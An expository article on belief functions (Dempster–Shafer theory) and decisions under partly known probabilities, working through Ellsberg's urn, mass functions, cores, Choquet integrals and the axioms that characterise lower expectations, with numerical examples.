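# Belief-function expectations and decisions under partly known probabilities

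## Partly known probabilities and belief functions

A belief function is a mathematical description of evidence that fixes the probabilities of some events and leaves others open. An ordinary probability distribution divides a total weight of 1 among individual outcomes. A belief function can also assign weight to a group of outcomes as a whole when the evidence does not justify dividing it among them. The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the underlying mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer built a general theory of evidence on it in a 1976 book, so the subject is often called Dempster–Shafer theory.

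The standard theory of choice ranks actions by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, so it needs a probability for every outcome. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *Decision-making with partial information*, point out that economists have concentrated almost entirely on two extreme cases. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of 1944, the decision-maker knows all the probabilities. In Leonard Savage's theory of 1954, the probabilities are purely subjective, and an observer infers them from the decision-maker's preferences. Most practical problems fall between these cases, because the decision-maker has decent frequencies for some events and no information about others. Belief functions matter for the theory of choice because they give this partial information an exact form, which makes it possible to ask what an action is worth.

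### Ellsberg's urn

The usual example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If one ball is drawn at random, the probability of red is 1/3 and the probability of black or yellow is 2/3, but the probability of black alone could be anything from 0 to 2/3. This kind of uncertainty, where the evidence doesn't determine a single probability, is called ambiguity. Ellsberg reported that many reasonable people bet under ambiguity in ways that no assignment of probabilities can explain.

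A *state* is one way the world may be; the urn has three, one for each colour. An *event* is a set of states. An *act* gives a consequence in each state, for example "$100 if the ball is black, nothing otherwise". A *utility* is a number that measures how desirable a consequence is to the person choosing. A *gamble* is an act with its consequences written as utilities. If $100 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the bet on black is the gamble (0, 1, 0) over red, black and yellow. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, frames the subject in these terms with finitely many states. The finite case contains nearly all the ideas.

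A *mass function* m puts non-negative weights on sets of states. The weights sum to 1 and the empty set gets none. The weight on a set is evidence that the truth lies somewhere in that set, and it carries no finer information than that. For the urn:

m(red) = 1/3 and m(black or yellow) = 2/3.

Every other set has mass zero. A set with positive mass is a *focal set*, so the urn has two. The mass of 2/3 belongs to the pair as a whole. Splitting it into 1/3 for each colour would be a mistake, because that would describe an urn known to hold exactly thirty balls of each, and we know less than that about Ellsberg's urn.

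For an event A, the *belief function* Bel(A) is the total mass of the focal sets that lie inside A, so it measures the evidence that implies A. The *plausibility* Pl(A) is the total mass of the focal sets that overlap A, so it measures the evidence that does not contradict A.

| Event | Bel | Pl |
|---|---|---|
| none of the colours (the empty set) | 0 | 0 |
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 2/3 |
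| yellow | 0 | 2/3 |
| red or black | 1/3 | 1 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| any colour | 1 | 1 |

A focal set is disjoint from A exactly when it lies inside the complement of A, so Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A). Disbelief in black would appear as a low plausibility, but Pl(black) is 2/3, so Bel(black) = 0 does not make black improbable. The table also shows that Bel, unlike probability, is not additive, since black and yellow each have belief 0 but "black or yellow" has belief 2/3.

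The masses and Bel contain the same information. The mass on a set A equals the sum of (−1)^(|A|−|B|) Bel(B) over all subsets B of A, where |A| is the number of states in A. For black-or-yellow this gives 2/3 − 0 − 0 = 2/3. For the set of all three colours it gives 1 − (1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3) + (1/3 + 0 + 0) = 0, as it should.

An act transfers the masses from states to consequences. The bet on red becomes an ordinary lottery, with mass 1/3 on $100 and 2/3 on nothing. The bet on black has mass 1/3 on nothing and 2/3 on the pair "nothing or $100". Denœux calls this an evidential lottery. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko also assume that two acts with the same masses on outcomes are equally good, so a bet on black and a bet on yellow must be equally good. This is a substantive assumption about the decision-maker. Someone with a hunch that whoever filled the urn likes yellow would reject it, because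 the mass function leaves out that hunch.

### Where the masses come from

Dempster's *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967) starts from a probability distribution on one space and a mapping that sends each point of that space to a *set* of points in another. Shafer later illustrated this with a coded message. Somebody picks a code at random from a list s₁, …, s_q, with known probabilities p₁, …, p_q, and uses it to encode a message. The recipient sees the encoded message but doesn't know which code was used. If the code was sᵢ, the message means "the truth lies in the set Γ(sᵢ)" and nothing more specific. The mass on a set A is the total probability of the codes sᵢ for which Γ(sᵢ) = A.

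The urn fits this model if we number the balls from 1 to 90, with the red balls numbered 1 to 30. The number on the drawn ball is the code, and each number has probability 1/90. Numbers 1 to 30 map to the set {red}. Numbers 31 to 90 map to {black, yellow}, because we are not told which of those balls are black and which are yellow. Adding the probabilities gives {red} a mass of 30/90 and {black, yellow} a mass of 60/90. The numbers have an ordinary probability distribution, and the imprecision comes from the mapping to sets. As Denœux notes, every mass function on a finite set of states has a source of this kind, and one code per focal set is enough to construct it.

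A simpler case is a witness of doubtful reliability who testifies to A. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, traces this example back to the seventeenth-century bishop George Hooper. With probability p the witness is reliable and A is true. Otherwise the testimony is worthless, and A may be true or false. So mass p goes on A and the remaining 1 − p goes on the whole space, which gives Bel(A) = p and Bel(not A) = 0. Unreliable here does not mean lying, since a known liar's testimony would be good evidence against A.

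Probability theory is one extreme of this framework. If every focal set is a single state, "lies inside A" and "overlaps A" are equivalent, so Bel equals Pl and both are an ordinary probability distribution. The other extreme is total ignorance, with all the mass on the whole space. Bel is then 0 for every event except the whole space, and Pl is 1 for every event except the empty one. Shafer counts this treatment of ignorance, with zero belief on both sides of a question, among the things that attracted readers to the 1976 book. Between these extremes, evidence can also be certain but imprecise, with all the mass on one smaller set, as when we know only that the culprit is one of three people.

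Belief functions also arise when someone knows the probabilities of the cells of a coarse partition but nothing about what happens inside the cells. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko describe an investor considering a firm that sells in Europe and in Asia. Sales in each region will be high or low, which makes four states. The investor knows from earlier studies that high Asian sales have probability p, but has no figures for Europe. The pair of states with high Asian sales therefore gets mass p, and the pair with low Asian sales gets mass 1 − p. If p = 0.7, high sales in both regions have belief 0 and plausibility 0.7, while high sales in at least one region have belief 0.7 and plausibility 1. For any partition, Bel(A) is the total probability of the cells that lie wholly inside A. The urn is another example, with red as one cell and black-or-yellow as the other. This formula requires a single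 partition, and adding a separate figure for Europe can produce knowledge that no belief function captures.

In another common case there is a full distribution p, but the decision-maker trusts it only with weight 1 − e. Each state ω then gets mass (1 − e)p(ω), and the remaining mass e goes on the whole space. This is the *contaminated model*: a share e of whatever generates the outcomes might be anything. For every event A other than the empty set and the whole space,

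Bel(A) = (1 − e)p(A) and Pl(A) = (1 − e)p(A) + e.

Setting e = 0 gives ordinary probability, and e = 1 gives total ignorance. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko derive this form from missing data. Suppose a file of 100 similar households shows 18 that suffered a loss, 72 that did not, and 10 with no record. Among the recorded cases the loss rate is 0.2, and the recorded share is 0.9. The belief in a loss is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and its plausibility is 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.28. An analyst who assumed that records go missing at random would drop the ten households with no record and report 0.2. Leaving their mass on the whole space avoids that assumption but gives an interval instead of a single number.

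In the insurance file, e comes from a count that anyone can check. In most uses of the contaminated model, e is a judgement about how far to trust p, and no data set supplies it. The calculations are the same in both cases, but a conclusion that depends on e being 0.1 rather than 0.02 is only as reliable as the basis for choosing that value.

### Capacities, compatible distributions and the core

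Since Bel need not be additive, it belongs to a wider class than probabilities. A *capacity* v is a set function with v(empty set) = 0 and v(whole space) = 1 that never falls when a set grows. That is a weak requirement. A capacity is *convex*, or 2-monotone, if for all events A and B

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B).

Probabilities satisfy this with equality. For black and yellow in the urn, the left side is 2/3 + 0 and the right side is 0 + 0. The difference, 2/3, is the mass on the pair.

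Belief functions satisfy a stronger condition, *complete monotonicity*, which extends the inequality to any number of events. For three events it requires

Bel(A or B or C) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) + Bel(C) − Bel(A and B) − Bel(A and C) − Bel(B and C) + Bel(A and B and C).

The inequality follows from counting masses. The right side is the inclusion–exclusion sum, which counts once the mass of each focal set that lies inside at least one of A, B and C. The left side also counts the mass of any focal set that lies inside their union but not inside any one of them. The same argument works for any number of events. Conversely, a capacity that satisfies the inequality for every number of events has a unique mass function with no negative masses. Every belief function is therefore convex, but some convex capacities would need a negative mass and so are not belief functions.

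The other way to describe partial knowledge is to list the probability distributions that it leaves open. A *credal set* is a closed convex set of distributions, all compatible with what the decision-maker knows. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. Every capacity v determines one such set, called its *core*, which contains the distributions P with P(A) ≥ v(A) for every event A. For the urn, the core contains the distributions that give red 1/3, black λ and yellow 2/3 − λ, where λ, the share of black balls, can take any value from 0 to 2/3.

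The word "core" comes from the theory of cooperative games, where v(S) is the amount that a coalition S of players can earn alone and the core is the set of ways to divide the total so that no coalition gets less than that. Here the states are the players, and they divide a total probability of 1. A core can be empty. With two states and v = 0.6 for each, a distribution would have to give each state at least 0.6, for a total of at least 1.2. Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, cite the standard result that the core is nonempty when v is convex, and they also describe its corners in that case. Each corner comes from adding the states one at a time in some order and giving each state the amount by which v rises when it joins. On the urn, the order red, black, yellow gives red 1/3, black 0 and yellow 2/3, while the order red, yellow, black gives red 1/3, yellow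 0 and black 2/3. These are the two ends of the range of λ, and the other four orders give the same two distributions.

For a belief function there is a more direct construction: share out each focal set's mass among the states in that set, in any proportions at all, and add up what each state receives. The red mass has to stay on red, while black and yellow can split their 2/3 however one likes. The construction is more interesting when focal sets overlap, as in an example from Denœux with three economic scenarios:

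m(1) = 0.4, m(1 or 2) = 0.2, m(3) = 0.1, m(1 or 2 or 3) = 0.3.

One allocation gives the whole 0.2 to scenario 2 and splits the 0.3 evenly, which produces the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The probability of scenario 1 is lowest, at Bel(1) = 0.4, when all the movable mass goes to other scenarios. It is highest, at Pl(1) = 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9, when scenario 1 receives all the mass it can.

The same reasoning covers any event A. Mass on a set inside A must stay in A, so P(A) is at least Bel(A), and sending all other mass outside A makes P(A) equal to Bel(A). Only mass on sets that overlap A can contribute to P(A), so P(A) is at most Pl(A). It takes more proof to show that every distribution in the core can be obtained by sharing out the masses. Denœux cites Dempster's work for the full result that the distributions obtained this way are exactly the members of the core. In the contaminated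 model, sharing out the loose mass e in every possible way gives all the mixtures (1 − e)p + e·q, where q can be any distribution.

### Lower bound or strength of evidence

These ideas came from several fields. The French mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced capacities, and the integral now named after him, in *Theory of Capacities*. Halpern and Pucella's *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation* dates that work to 1953, while Suppes and Zanotti's *On using random relations to generate upper and lower probabilities* (1977) dates it to 1955. In the 1960s, Dempster wanted to draw statistical conclusions about unknown parameters without prior probabilities, and his method gave upper and lower probabilities instead of single ones. Shafer's 1973 dissertation and 1976 book renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief", gave them their own axioms,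 and extended them to non-statistical evidence. A couple of years after the dissertation, Shafer discovered that Choquet's student André Revuz had long since published the theorem Shafer thought most important in it. In papers of 1986 and 1989, the economist David Schmeidler used Choquet's integral to define expectation for capacities in general, which made capacities usable in a theory of choice.

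Shafer's renaming concealed a disagreement that has never been fully resolved. In *Two Views of Belief*, Halpern and Fagin (1990) called the two sides "belief as generalized probability" and "belief as evidence".

When belief is viewed as generalized probability, an event has a probability that the decision-maker does not know, and Bel is the lowest value that probability could have. This view fits Ellsberg's urn, because counting the balls would reveal the probability of drawing black. Bel(black) = 0 because the urn might contain no black balls.

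On the view of belief as evidence, Bel(A) measures how strongly the evidence supports A, and it need not have an unknown probability behind it. Shafer's favourite example was a farmhouse in Kansas. He wanted to remove the wall between the kitchen and the next room, and wondered which of the two had been the original building. His evidence was hints from the ceiling and the crawl space, talk with neighbours, and experience of how people did things in Kansas, none of which is partial information about a frequency. Suppose a neighbour says it was the kitchen, and Shafer takes the neighbour to be reliable with probability 0.7. Then Bel(kitchen) = 0.7 and Bel(other room) = 0, because the testimony settles the question with probability 0.7 and settles nothing with probability 0.3. This account does not involve a "true probability that the kitchen came first", and it is hard to say what that would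 be.

Critics of Shafer's 1976 book, including the philosopher Peter Williams, wanted to treat degrees of belief as cautious betting rates, or roughly, as lower bounds on a set of probabilities. Shafer replied that such a theory can be built, and that Williams and later Peter Walley built one, but that "it is a different theory". The two theories compare real evidence with different standard examples. In Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, the standard examples for belief functions are the partly reliable witness and the randomly coded message, where chance determines what the evidence means. Probability bounds use chance set-ups with incompletely known odds, where chance determines the fact itself. Ellsberg's urn fits both descriptions, so it is a convenient teaching example but a poor one for showing how the theories differ.

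While the evidence stays fixed, the arithmetic is the same on either view, because Bel is the minimum over the core whether or not anyone believes that the core contains the true distribution. The disagreement matters when new evidence arrives, because, as Denœux stresses, the two theories condition on it by different rules. It also affects what can justify caution. Someone who takes Bel as a lower bound can defend a pessimistic choice by pointing to a distribution that may well be the true one, whereas someone who takes it as strength of evidence needs another reason for focusing on the worst state in a focal set. Shafer's book offered no decision rule. Shafer drafted one in 1982, but the paper was not published until 2016, by which time others had proposed several.

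## Three ways to calculate the expectation

A decision-maker with a belief function Bel can value each gamble by its lower expectation, a cautious counterpart of expected utility, and choose the gamble with the highest value. Three formulas give the lower expectation, and for belief functions they always agree. The first uses only the values of Bel, the second uses the masses, and the third uses the distributions in the core. The first two suit someone who reads Bel as strength of evidence, because neither involves an unknown true distribution. The third suits someone who reads Bel as a lower bound on probability.

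### The formulas

Suppose the gamble X has the values x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. The *Choquet sum* starts from the lowest value, which the decision-maker gets at least, and adds each step up to the next value, multiplied by the belief that X will exceed the level below:

x₁ + (x₂ − x₁)·Bel(X > x₁) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)·Bel(X > xₙ₋₁).

With an ordinary probability in place of Bel, this sum is the usual expected value, added up in a different order. Halpern and Pucella draw each state as a column whose width is its probability and whose height is its utility, so the expected value is the total area. The textbook formula adds the columns, while the Choquet sum cuts the same area into horizontal strips and adds those. Each strip's length is the probability that the utility exceeds the strip's lower edge. The strip method also works for a belief function, which gives every strip a length even when it doesn't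 give every column a width, as with black in Ellsberg's urn.

The second formula takes the worst value of X in each focal set and averages these minima, using the masses as weights:

the sum, over all focal sets A, of m(A) × (the lowest value of X in A).

Denœux points out that this calculation combines two older rules. It takes the worst case within each focal set, following the maximin rule that Abraham Wald proposed for choice under ignorance, and then averages these worst cases across focal sets, as expected utility does. It reduces to expected utility when every focal set is a single state, and to maximin when there is only one focal set.

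The third formula is the smallest expected value of X over all distributions in the core. Dempster defined the lower expectation this way in 1967.

For a bet that pays 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise, all three formulas give Bel(A). In Ellsberg's urn the bet on red is therefore worth 1/3 and the bet on black is worth 0.

### Four stocks

Denœux uses the example of an investor choosing between the stocks of several companies. The payoffs depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs. The mass function from the previous section represents the evidence, assigning 0.4 to scenario 1, 0.2 to scenarios 1 and 2 together, 0.1 to scenario 3, and 0.3 to all three together.

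| Act | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
| f2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | 30.2 | 54.8 |
| f3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | 2.8 | 49.7 |
| f4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | 22.3 | 49.3 |

Take f1. For the Choquet sum, the values in rising order are 23, 25 and 37. The stock pays more than 23 in scenarios 1 and 2, and Bel(1 or 2) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. It pays more than 25 only in scenario 1, and Bel(1) = 0.4. So the lower expectation is

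23 + 2(0.6) + 12(0.4) = 29.0.

For the mass formula, the worst values in the four focal sets are 37, 25, 23 and 23, which gives

0.4(37) + 0.2(25) + 0.1(23) + 0.3(23) = 29.0.

For the core, we need the compatible distribution that is worst for f1. This stock does worst in scenario 3, so all of the loose 0.3 goes there. The 0.2 can't go to scenario 3, because the evidence behind it rules that scenario out, so it goes to scenario 2. The result is the distribution (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and

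0.4(37) + 0.2(25) + 0.4(23) = 29.0.

Any other way of sharing out the masses does at least as well. The distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), for example, makes f1 worth 30.6.

Lower expectation ranks the stocks f2, f1, f4, f3, from highest to lowest. Stock f3 comes last even though its payoff of 96 is the largest in the table. That payoff occurs only in scenario 2, and Bel(2) = 0, so replacing 96 with 1,000 would leave f3's lower expectation at 2.8.

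The worst distribution also differs from act to act, so comparing lower expectations means comparing acts under different distributions. For f2 the worst distribution is (0.6, 0, 0.4), since f2 pays more in scenario 2 than in scenario 1. Under that distribution, f1 has an expectation of 31.4 and f2 has 30.2. So f2 does not have the higher expectation under every compatible distribution, even though its lower and upper expectations are both higher than f1's.

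### Why the formulas agree

The proof has two steps. The first shows that the smallest expected value of X over the core is the mass-weighted average of the minima of X over the focal sets. Every distribution in the core comes from dividing each focal set's mass among the states in that set. A focal set A therefore contributes at least m(A) times the lowest value of X in A, and it contributes exactly that amount when all its mass is on a worst state. We can divide each mass independently, so we can put every mass on a worst state of its own focal set at the same time. The resulting distribution is in the core and has the smallest possible expected value.

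The second step connects the masses to the Choquet sum by regrouping. The lowest value of X in A is x₁ plus some of the increments between successive values. The increment from xₖ to xₖ₊₁ is included exactly when every state in A has a value above xₖ. For f1 and the focal set {1, 2}, the lowest value is 25, so we start at 23 and add the increment of 2 but not the increment of 12.

The step above xₖ counts only for the focal sets that lie inside the event "X > xₖ", and the total mass of those sets is Bel(X > xₖ) by definition. Multiplying each step by its total mass and adding the results therefore gives the Choquet sum. In the example, the step of 2 is multiplied by 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the step of 12 is multiplied by 0.4.

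### The upper expectation

The upper expectation comes from the same construction with the best cases in place of the worst. In the mass formula, take the highest value in each focal set. In the core, take the largest expected value. In the Choquet sum, replace Bel by Pl. For f1, Pl(1 or 2) and Pl(1) are both 0.9, so the upper expectation is

23 + 2(0.9) + 12(0.9) = 35.6.

There is no need for a separate theory of upper expectations, because a change of sign turns one into the other:

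upper expectation of X = −(lower expectation of −X).

This is because the worst state for −X is the best state for X. The gamble −f1 has values −37, −25 and −23, and its Choquet sum is −37 + 12·Bel(2 or 3) + 2·Bel(3) = −37 + 1.2 + 0.2 = −35.6. If the utilities are amounts of money, a cautious buyer would pay up to 29.0 for f1, while an equally cautious seller who had to provide its payoffs would ask for at least 35.6.

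Losses need some care for this reason. In the insurance file of the previous section, a loss had belief 0.18 and plausibility 0.28, and the belief in no loss was 0.72. Suppose a loss costs 100 and anything else costs nothing. The lower expectation is −100 + 100(0.72) = −28, so a cautious valuation charges the household for the *plausibility* of a loss. Marinacci and Montrucchio (2003), in *Introduction to the Mathematics of Ambiguity*, mention another integral, due to Šipoš, which splits a gamble into gains and losses, integrates the two parts separately and subtracts. It agrees with Choquet's integral when no value is negative. Here it would give −100 × 0.18 = −18, the optimistic figure. It also depends on where the zero of the utility scale lies, which is usually arbitrary. Choquet's integral avoids that problem, since adding a constant to every utility just adds the constant to the value.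 (This is one of several properties that together characterise the expectation.)

### What the calculation costs

The core usually contains infinitely many distributions, but an expected value always reaches its minimum at a corner, so it is enough to check the corners. Each order of the states can give a different corner, and n states have n! orders, which is 6 for three states and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. The other two formulas replace this search with a finite sum.

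If the masses are known, one pass through the focal sets gives the expectation. If Bel is given by a formula or table instead, the Choquet sum can be calculated by sorting the n states by utility and using at most n − 1 values of Bel. Another gamble may put the states in a different order, which requires different values of Bel.

The difficulty is the size of the belief function itself. A set of n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, and each can be a focal set, so three states allow up to 7 focal sets and twenty allow up to 1,048,575. Marinacci and Montrucchio note that the masses and the values of Bel carry the same amount of information in the general case, so switching formulas doesn't make the problem smaller.

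In practice the masses often have a simple pattern. According to *Partially Specified Belief Functions* (2013), the number of focal sets is small in most cases, which makes calculation from the masses efficient. The contaminated model is a good example. With twenty states it has at most 21 focal sets, namely the single states and the whole space, and the mass formula reduces to

(1 − e) × (expected value under p) + e × (lowest value of X).

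Here the cautious valuation takes hardly more computation than an ordinary expected value. A belief function with a different mass on every subset of twenty states would take far more, but it is hard to see how anyone would obtain the million or so masses it requires.

### Convex and other capacities

The Choquet sum is defined for any capacity v, with v in place of Bel, but it agrees with the other two formulas only for some capacities.

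On a finite set of states, the Choquet integral equals the weighted sum of minima for any capacity v, because the formula that recovers masses from Bel works for every capacity and the ladder argument doesn't require the masses to be positive. If v isn't a belief function, though, at least one weight is negative, so "average of the worst cases" no longer describes the sum well.

Rescaling an example from Marinacci and Montrucchio gives a convex capacity on three states that assigns 0 to each single state, 1/2 to each pair and 1 to the whole space. The weights are 1/2 on each pair and −1/2 on the whole space. For the gamble (1, 2, 3), the Choquet sum is 1 + 1/2 + 0 = 1.5, and the weighted minima give ½(1 + 1 + 2) − ½(1) = 1.5. The core contains the distributions that give no state more than 1/2, and its worst member for this gamble, (1/2, 1/2, 0), also gives 1.5. All three formulas agree,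 but the first step of the proof fails because minimizing the expected value would require assigning the −1/2 to the best state, state 3, which would give that state a negative probability.

Convex capacities need a different argument. Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026) write the Choquet sum from the highest value down, which for f1 is 12(0.4) + 2(0.6) + 23(1). Collecting the terms by payoff gives 37(0.4) + 25(0.6 − 0.4) + 23(1 − 0.6). Each payoff is weighted by the amount Bel rises when its state is added to the set of states with higher payoffs. The weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 are the worst distribution for f1 found above. For any capacity, the Choquet sum is an expected value under weights of this kind.

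Every distribution in the core gives each event "X > xₖ" at least the probability v gives it, so the expectation of X under any of them is at least the Choquet sum. The sum equals the minimum expectation over the core if its weights form a distribution in the core. For a convex capacity they always do, because they are one of the corners from the previous section. Marinacci and Montrucchio also prove the converse, that the capacity is convex if the Choquet sum equals the minimum over the core for every gamble. Halpern and Pucella credit Schmeidler with extending the equality to arbitrary capacities, which is too broad given this converse.

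For example, it fails when v(1 or 2) = v(1 or 3) = 0.6 and every other event except the whole space gets 0. A distribution in the core can give at most 0.4 each to states 2 and 3, so it must give at least 0.2 to state 1. But the Choquet value of a bet on state 1 is v(1) = 0. The sum is still a lower bound, but it is lower than it needs to be.

When the core is empty, as in the two-state example of the previous section, there are no distributions to minimise over, but the Choquet sum still exists. In that example, it is 0.6 for a bet on either state, although no single distribution gives both bets an expectation that high.

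The equality can also fail for a convex capacity if the decision-maker's credal set is smaller than the core. Halpern and Pucella take three distributions on three states. The first assigns probability 0 to state 1, 3/8 to state 2 and 5/8 to state 3. The second moves each number on to the next state, with state 3's number going to state 1, and the third repeats the move. The lowest probability is 0 for each state and 3/8 for each pair. The lower expectation of the gamble (1, 2, 3) over these distributions is 13/8, but the Choquet sum is 1 + 3/8 + 0 = 11/8. Adding a fourth distribution, (5/8, 3/8, 0), leaves the lowest probabilities unchanged but reduces the lower expectation to 11/8.

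*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) gives a short proof that the Choquet sum never exceeds the lower expectation. The sum can use a different distribution for each strip, whichever makes that strip shortest, but the lower expectation has to use one distribution for all of them. The paper adds that the two are equal when the lower probabilities are convex. That is correct if the credal set is the whole core, but the three distributions above have convex lower probabilities and still give different answers. A decision-maker who knows more than the lowest probability of each event therefore has to minimise over the actual credal set, because the Choquet sum uses only those lowest probabilities.

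## The axioms that single out belief-function expectations

The three formulas use a belief function to calculate a value for each gamble. Suppose instead that we know only the values, given by a rule E that assigns every gamble X a number E(X), such as the highest price a cautious buyer would pay for it. Which properties of E guarantee that these values come from a belief function? The answer shows what a person accepts by valuing gambles this way, and how belief functions differ from single probabilities and from credal sets in general.

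Every rule E below is monotone and positively affinely homogeneous. *Monotone* means that E(X) ≥ E(Y) whenever the gamble X pays at least as much as the gamble Y in every state. *Positively affinely homogeneous* means that E(aX + b) = aE(X) + b for every number b and every a ≥ 0, so doubling every payoff doubles the value, and adding 5 to every payoff adds 5 to the value. Without this second property, changing the unit or zero of the utility scale, which are arbitrary, could reverse the ranking of two gambles.

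The rules differ in how they value a sum X + Y, which pays in each state what X and Y pay together.

| Further property of E | What E must then be |
|---|---|
| Additivity: E(X + Y) = E(X) + E(Y) for all gambles | the expected value under one probability distribution |
| Superadditivity: E(X + Y) ≥ E(X) + E(Y) for all gambles | the lower expectation over a credal set |
| Comonotonic additivity: E(X + Y) = E(X) + E(Y) for comonotonic gambles | the Choquet integral for a capacity |
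| Superadditivity and comonotonic additivity | the Choquet integral for a convex capacity |
| Comonotonic additivity and inclusion–exclusion for maxima and minima | the Choquet integral for a belief function |

### Hedges

In Ellsberg's urn, the cautious value of a bet on black is 0, and so is the value of a bet on yellow. Somebody who holds both bets wins 1 whenever the ball is not red, which has a known probability of 2/3, so the two bets together are worth 2/3. They hedge each other: each pays where the other fails, so the unknown proportion of black to yellow balls stops mattering. Superadditivity allows a hedge to add value. Under an additive rule, the values of the two bets must sum to 2/3, so at least one of them is worth 1/3 or more. A bet on red is worth 1/3, so nobody who strictly prefers it to each of the other two can be using an additive rule.

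Wakker (1990), in *Characterizing Optimism and Pessimism Directly through Comonotonicity*, gives an example with two states. One act is worth 17 in the first state and 13 in the second, and another is worth 1 and 7. An equal mixture of the two is worth 9 and 10, so the gap between the states is 1, compared with 4 and 6 for the original acts. In Wakker's account, a pessimist welcomes this reduction in uncertainty, while an optimist, who expects uncertainty to turn out well, does not. The upper expectation on the urn matches the optimist's attitude, since it assigns 2/3 to each of the bets on black and yellow but no more than 2/3 to both together.

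Two gambles are *comonotonic* if they never move in opposite directions between two states. A bet on black and a bet on black-or-yellow are comonotonic because no change of colour improves one and worsens the other. The bet on black is worth 0, and the bet on black-or-yellow is worth 2/3. Their sum pays 0 on red, 2 on black and 1 on yellow. Its worst value in the focal set {black, yellow} is 1, so it is also worth 2/3. The values add because neither bet hedges the other.

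The four stocks show how much a hedge can add to the lower expectation. Stocks f2 and f3 are comonotonic, since both do best in scenario 2, next best in scenario 1 and worst in scenario 3. Their lower expectations are 30.2 and 2.8, and their sum (53, 166, 3) has a lower expectation of exactly 33.0. Stocks f1 and f2 move in opposite directions between scenarios 1 and 2. Their lower expectations are 29.0 and 30.2, which total 59.2, but their sum (86, 95, 25) has a lower expectation of 61.6. The extra 2.4 comes entirely from the focal set {1, 2}, where the worst values of f1 and f2 are 25 and 49, totaling 74, while the worst value of their sum is 86. The difference of 12, multiplied by the set's mass of 0.2, is 2.4.

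### Additive and superadditive rules

The theorem for additive rules is old, and the proofs of the others follow the same pattern. Let P(A) be the value of a bet that pays 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. If A and B are disjoint, the bets on A and on B add up to the bet on "A or B", so additivity of E makes P additive. Monotonicity keeps P(A) between 0 and 1. Every gamble is a weighted sum of bets on its possible values, so E(X) is the expected value of X under P.

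If superadditivity replaces additivity, E is the lower expectation over some credal set. Halpern and Pucella credit this theorem to the statistician Peter Huber's 1981 book. The main step uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result about linear functions, which gives, for any gamble X₀, an additive rule L that equals E at X₀ and is never less than E. If X is never negative, then L(X) ≥ E(X) ≥ 0, so L is monotone. Also, L(1) ≥ 1 and L(−1) ≥ −1, so L(1) = 1. By the theorem for additive rules, L is the expected value under some distribution. Repeating this for every gamble produces a collection of distributions, and E(X) is the smallest expected value of X in the collection.

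The collection isn't unique, because adding mixtures of its members doesn't change any minimum. But only one such collection is closed and convex, and it consists of every distribution whose expected values are never below E. Closed convex credal sets and lower expectations therefore correspond one to one.

The assumptions in Peter Walley's version of the theorem are easier to read as rules for a buyer. The price E(X) of a gamble X is at least its lowest payoff, the price scales with the stakes, and the price of a sum is at least the sum of the prices. The last rule is reasonable because a buyer willing to pay E(X) for X and E(Y) for Y could buy both to get X + Y. These rules imply monotonicity. If Y is never below X, then Y − X cannot lose money, so E(Y) ≥ E(X) + E(Y − X) ≥ E(X). They also imply that adding a sure amount b raises the price by exactly b, because adding b raises it by at least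 b and subtracting b again lowers it by at most b.

A weak point in the argument about two purchases is its assumption that the first purchase doesn't change the buyer's willingness to make the second. This assumption is part of what the axioms mean when payoffs are utilities, but it may be false for large sums of money.

### Comonotonic additivity

A superadditive rule need not come from a capacity. The previous section's example of three distributions for which the Choquet sum was too low shows this. One distribution gives states 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 0, 3/8 and 5/8, and the other two rotate these numbers among the states. A bet on states 2 and 3 has a lower expectation of 3/8, and a bet on state 3 alone has 0. The bets are comonotonic, meaning they never move in opposite directions, so comonotonic additivity would require their sum (0, 1, 2) to have a lower expectation of 3/8. It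 is actually 5/8, because no distribution in the set is worst for both bets.

In *Integral representation without additivity* (1986), David Schmeidler proved that if a rule is monotone and comonotonically additive, and assigns 1 to a sure 1, it is the Choquet integral for a capacity v, where v(A) is the value of a bet on A. Marinacci and Montrucchio give a proof that does not assume homogeneity. Since X is comonotonic with itself, E(2X) = 2E(X), and the same reasoning covers all positive fractions. Monotonicity extends the result to all positive numbers, because fractions approximate them arbitrarily closely from above and below. Constants are comonotonic with everything, so adding a sure amount to X adds the same amount to E(X).

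All that remains is to cut the gamble into layers. Stock f1, with payoffs of 37, 25 and 23, is a sure 23, plus 2 times a bet on scenarios 1 and 2, plus 12 times a bet on scenario 1. The bets are on nested events, so the layers are comonotonic with one another and their values add:

E(f1) = 23 + 2·v(1 or 2) + 12·v(1).

This is the Choquet sum. The same argument works for any gamble with finitely many values.

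The converse, that every Choquet integral is comonotonically additive, follows from the weights in the previous section. Once the states are ordered from best to worst, the Choquet integral is an ordinary expected value whose weights are the successive increases of v. Two comonotonic gambles and their sum can share one order, so the same weights apply to all three. With two states and v(1) = 0.3, v(2) = 0.4, the weights are (0.6, 0.4) when state 2 pays more and (0.3, 0.7) when state 1 pays more. The rule is additive within each group of gambles, so a hedge can add value only when it combines gambles from both groups.

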